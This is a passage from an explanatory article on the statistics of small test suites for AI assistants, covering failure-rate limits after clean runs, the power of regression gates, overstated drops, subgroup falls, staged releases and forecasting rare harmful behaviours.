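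| Items, all passed | Upper limit on the failure rate | Rule of three | Failures a month at that limit, in 50,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | about 7,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | about 2,900 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | about 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | about 50 |

A limit of 5.8% may be acceptable for vague answers, but not for severe failures. If the assistant discloses another customer's data in one conversation in 1,000, it does so about 50 times a month, yet a suite of 50 random items would produce no disclosures 95% of the time. The team would need about 3,000 items for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

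The limit also holds only if the grader catches every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers who find no reported harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it and how many patients they studied. For 50 passing items, the limit rises from 5.8% to 7.3% if the grader catches 80% of bad answers, and to 29% if it catches 20%.

The team also has to count what users would experience, such as harmful responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, an early model. The company sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a harmful response. A reader can calculate a confidence interval for the share of such prompts, 0.3% to 3.1%, but not for the share of responses that were harmful.

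Finally, the limit applies only to questions like the ones in the suite. Kaur compared the wording of two public safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. A clean run on these benchmarks therefore puts no limit on failures in ordinary conversations. Because the queries came from ordinary use, the comparison doesn't show that the benchmarks are bad tests of deliberate attacks.

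### How much a pass changes the odds

A team that already has some idea of how often things go wrong can calculate how far a pass should change it. Kaur does this for clean runs by comparing how probable they are under a high failure rate and under one half as high. After 520 clean prompts, the odds of a 1% rate over a 0.5% rate fall by a factor of nearly 14. For 0.1% against 0.05%, the same clean run lowers the odds by only about a quarter. (Kaur also finds that, at 1%, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single failure. But a 1% rate would produce about five failures in 520 prompts, so a single failure favours the lower rate too.)

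The same reasoning works for a gate that compares two versions. Suppose one change in five lowers the true pass rate from 90% to 85%, and the other four do no harm. The team runs 100 items on each version, using different items, and blocks a change if the drop is significant at the one-sided 5% level. This test has a power of about 28%, so it releases 72% of the bad changes and 95% of the harmless ones. The probability that a released change is bad is therefore

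(0.20 × 0.72) / (0.20 × 0.72 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 16%

The pass has lowered the probability of a regression from 20% to 16%. A block is much more informative, raising it to 59%.

Other gates do better. The error rates calculated earlier for paired gates, again with one change in five causing a five-point drop, give these results:

| Gate | Probability of a regression after a pass |
|---|---|
| No gate | 20% |
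| Regression test, 100 different items per version | 16% |
| Regression test, 50 paired items | about 16% |
| Regression test, 200 paired items | 7% |
| Non-inferiority with a five-point margin, 50 paired items | 2% |
| Non-inferiority with a five-point margin, 200 paired items | 1% |

With 50 items, a pass is much stronger evidence against a regression when it comes from the non-inferiority gate. But this gate also blocks two thirds of harmless changes, so a block raises the probability of a regression only from 20% to 27%.

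People nevertheless tend to read "no significant difference" as "no difference", which *Statistical significance and its critics* calls a well-known fallacy. Pipelines make this mistake easier because they usually show the same green tick whether the data ruled out a large drop or were too few to reveal one. The phrase "tested at the 95% level" can also sound like 95% confidence in the release, although it only means that 95% of harmless changes pass. The release record can also make the gate look more useful than it is. In the first example, 84% of released changes turn out to be fine, but 80% would have been fine without the gate.

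### Falls that the average hides

Suppose 20 of the support assistant's 200 items are about partial refunds, and a change lowers the true pass rate on those items from 90% to 60%. The overall pass rate falls by only three points, which the full suite detects about 45% of the time. A paired test on the 20 partial-refund items would detect the fall nearly 80% of the time. If the change also raises the pass rate on the other items by 3.3 points, the overall rate doesn't change.

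Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, shows that two models can have the same score but get different items right. Compression makes a model cheaper to run by storing its numbers less precisely. Of 1,707 published comparisons of a compressed model with its original on one task, 145 had exactly equal scores, but in 128 of those the two models got different items right. In the most extreme case, out of 198 items, the compressed model got 34 wrong that the original had got right, and 34 right that the original had got wrong. McNemar's test correctly finds no evidence of a fall in the average in that case, but a company would still want to know if its assistant had gained 34 easy questions and lost 34 about refunds.

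Splitting a small suite into subgroups leaves few items in each. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing translation into Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, has 180 hidden items but only about nine for each linguistic feature. The feature scores will be used to find weaknesses, not to rank systems. That is sensible, because even nine passes out of nine on pass/fail items would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 28%.

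The suite may also contain no items from the affected subgroup. In March 2026, Anthropic changed its coding agent to discard old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the agent discarded it on every later turn too, and became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed code reviews, several kinds of automated test and internal use, and finding the cause took over a week. Adding items to a suite can't reveal such a bug if every item starts in a new session.

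### Why the drops a weak suite finds look too large

When a weak suite flags a regression, it usually overstates the size. In the gate with 100 different items per version, the measured drop has a standard error of 4.7 points, and the gate blocks only if that drop exceeds about 7.7 points. It therefore catches a true drop of five points only when chance adds at least about 2.7 points to the measurement. When it does, the measured drop averages 10.6 points, more than twice the true size. For a true drop of two points, the average is 9.4.

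With 80% power, the average overstatement is only 14%. The overstatement comes from looking only at results that passed a high threshold, so it affects improvements as well. If a prompt scores 11 points higher on a small suite, its true gain is probably smaller.

This can lead to a bad decision even when the regression is real. A team might accept a five-point loss for a much cheaper model but reject an 11-point loss. The error can also make a repair look better than it is, because the score will probably rise on new items even if the developer has fixed nothing. After a block, the team can run both versions on new items and use only that result to estimate the size of the drop.

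In Anthropic's April 2026 case, the broader tests found the 3% drop in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so chance is a less likely explanation than if only one model had shown it. But the company picked out this evaluation because it showed a drop, so the true drop may still be somewhat smaller than 3%.

### How often comparisons are too weak

In 2020, Card and colleagues showed that some standard language tests were too small to reliably detect improvements of the size that papers claimed on them. More recent studies find similar problems, although they define "too small" differently.

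Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, collected improvements from papers that used a language model as the judge. Seventeen were on MT-Bench, a test with 80 items. Converted to a scale from 0 to 5, their median was 0.17 points, and all 17 were below 0.54, the smallest difference that Anand considers detectable. The paper also collected 53 improvements in win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one system's answer, and 70% of these were below the corresponding limit.

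An ordinary significance test might still have accepted some of those results, because Anand's limit includes disagreement between judges about which system is better, and adding items can't reduce that. A gain of 0.17 points may reflect a real preference of the judge in the paper that another judge would not share. Anand also chose one of the nine judges on the panel for its weakness, which raises the limit. Using MT-Bench's own scoring instructions instead of Anand's lowered the limit only from 0.61 to 0.56 points with 30 items, so the median gain would still be well below it.

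Singh asked whether published comparisons of compressed models could support a claim that nothing had changed. The comparisons came from two collections, one mostly of older models compressed by volunteers and the other from a single company's newer releases. With an equivalence margin of two points in either direction, 69% of the comparisons in the first collection and 78% in the second were inconclusive, showing neither equivalence nor a detectable difference.

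Singh also checked 16 published claims that compression had done no meaningful harm. None was backed by a margin set in advance or by published item-level results for the tasks in question. Only 11 included enough information to judge the size of the test, and just one of those was based on fewer items than Singh's formula requires. But the formula requires too few items. It uses the multiplier for a one-sided test, which gives a two-sided equivalence test a power of 60% instead of the stated 80%. Reaching 80% takes about 39% more items, so more of the 11 might fall short. The missing margins are a clearer problem with these claims than the size of the tests.

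For safety tests, Kaur calculated the power of eight public suites to detect a halving of the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 15% to 59%, and reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per version. At a starting rate of 8%, half of the suites were large enough to reach 80% power. Kaur assumed these harm rates and treated the two versions' results as independent.

When She and Lin replaced Meta's 519-question test of a product in use with 100 random questions, the rankings of past runs had a Kendall correlation of 0.75 with those from the full test. Ignoring ties, this means that about one pair of runs in eight came out in the opposite order. Pairs with similar scores must have switched order more often. The subsets reused answers from the full runs, so the figure doesn't include the noise from running the agent again.

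Other comparisons have plenty of power. *evalci* reanalysed a public leaderboard and found that two thirds of the gaps between neighbouring models were significant after correction for multiple comparisons. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) combined several benchmarks to compare a Llama model with a compressed version that scored 0.79 points lower. The item-by-item comparison gave a p-value of about 0.00002.

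### What small suites do well

Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 tasks on the grounds that changes to an agent early in development often have large, obvious effects. This reasoning is statistically sound. With 50 items per version, even an unpaired test detects a drop from 95% to 60% more than 99% of the time.

Twenty items can be enough to detect a large drop in the pass rate. If a gate requires 17 of 20 items to pass, a version with a true pass rate of 95% clears the gate 98% of the time, and a version at 60% clears it only 1.6% of the time. If one change in five causes a drop that large and the rest leave the rate at 95%, clearing the gate lowers the probability of such a drop from 20% to 0.4%. A passing result is therefore strong evidence against a broken tool or a missing instruction. It is only weak evidence against a slight decline, because a version at 90% would still clear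 the gate about 87% of the time.

A small suite also works well as a set of checks for specific faults. If the assistant once promised a refund after the deadline, an item that recreates the conversation tests whether that fault has come back. One run is enough if the fault makes the item fail every time. If it makes the item fail half the time, five runs have a 97% chance of catching it. The items don't need to be a random sample, because the team isn't estimating a rate. But without a random sample, passing all 20 past failures doesn't give an upper limit on the share of customers who will get a bad answer.

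A test suite built from past failures can be one-sided. An assistant that refuses every refund would pass every test for wrongly promised refunds. Anthropic therefore recommends testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it shouldn't. It tested web search this way, with questions that need a search and questions that don't.

A developer can read all the answers to 50 items, which is rarely possible with 5,000. Reading them can reveal grading faults that affect the score more than sampling error does. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After the company fixed such faults and gave the model less restrictive surrounding software, the score rose to 95%.

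Careful selection of items can also make a suite smaller without losing much statistical power. McNemar's test uses only the items whose results change, so Kübler and colleagues advise removing those whose results are unlikely to change. They cut one large benchmark, MMLU-Pro, by almost half and kept most of the items whose results changed. This works well for testing compression, which mainly affects items the model only narrowly got right or wrong. Removing items is riskier when testing a new prompt or tool, which can cause failures on items that have always passed.

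A small suite is no longer enough when the product is good and the team cares about small declines. Anthropic also says mature agents may need larger and harder suites.

### What to add to a small suite

When a team knows which situations are dangerous, it can write items for them rather than rely on random sampling to include them. Suppose someone asks about another person's order in 1% of conversations, and the assistant reveals private data in a fifth of those. Fifty random items have a 10% chance of exposing the fault, while 50 items about other people's orders are practically certain to expose it. If all 50 pass, the failure rate in such conversations is at most 5.8%, which adds at most 0.058% to the overall rate. A random suite would need about 5,000 items, all passing, to give an equally low limit.

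This calculation works only if the items resemble real conversations and the team knows how common those conversations are. It also covers only the situations somebody thought of. The team can check whether the items catch faults by planting one, for example by removing the privacy instruction from the prompt. Kaur recommends a similar check with a model known to have the dangerous ability. If a test procedure flags 90% of faulty versions and 10% of good ones, one clean result divides the odds of a fault by nine. If it flags 85% of good versions instead of 10%, a clean result divides the odds by only 1.5, so the share of successful attacks alone doesn't show how useful a test is.

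A staged release gives the new version to a small share of customers first. If 10% of the support assistant's customers get it for a week, the new version handles about 1,170 conversations and the old version 10,500. Comparing the two would detect a fall from 90% to 85% more than 99% of the time, and a two-point fall about 64% of the time. The five-point fall would cause about 58 extra wrong answers, costing roughly $230, compared with the $5,000 for two weeks with all customers.

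These figures assume that the company assigns customers to versions at random and can tell which answers were wrong. In practice, it may know only whether the customer asked for a person or contacted the company again. A week may also be too short to discover that a refund never arrived. Testing the version on customers is not acceptable when even one failure would be too many.

Monitoring after release covers the questions customers ask, including ones nobody predicted, but it usually doesn't include a grade for each answer. Anthropic notes that user feedback is sparse, comes from people who choose to give it, and leans towards severe problems. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, users began reporting worse answers in early August 2025, but at first the company could not easily distinguish these reports from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation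 in late August and found three infrastructure bugs. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A team can make monitoring more sensitive by having staff grade a random sample of conversations every week, so that it doesn't depend on complaints.

The remaining option is to extrapolate from common behaviour to rare behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability p that each test question produces the unwanted behaviour, even if no response has shown it. It then examines how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of questions increases. In its statistical model, −ln p for the riskiest question shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold.

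For example, suppose one question in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1%. The values of −ln p are 6.9 and 4.6, a ratio of two thirds. Applying the same ratio again gives the forecasts in the last two rows:

| Share of questions | Failure probability of at least | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.1% | 6.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 1% | 4.6 |
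| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 4.6% | 3.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 13% | 2.0 |

The actual method fits a line to the ten highest values in the test, so a few unusual questions can change the forecast a lot. Jones and colleagues tried it on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 questions to predict the probability for the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the questions. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large.

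The forecasts assume that future questions come from the same source as the test questions and that the pattern continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked the pattern for up to three orders of magnitude, but they did not study users who adapt their questions to the model. The method also needs much more than one run per item. The researchers could calculate most of their probabilities directly from the model's token probabilities, but when they had to sample whole answers, they drew 100 to 500 for each question. A team with 50 items would probably do better to put that effort into writing new ones.
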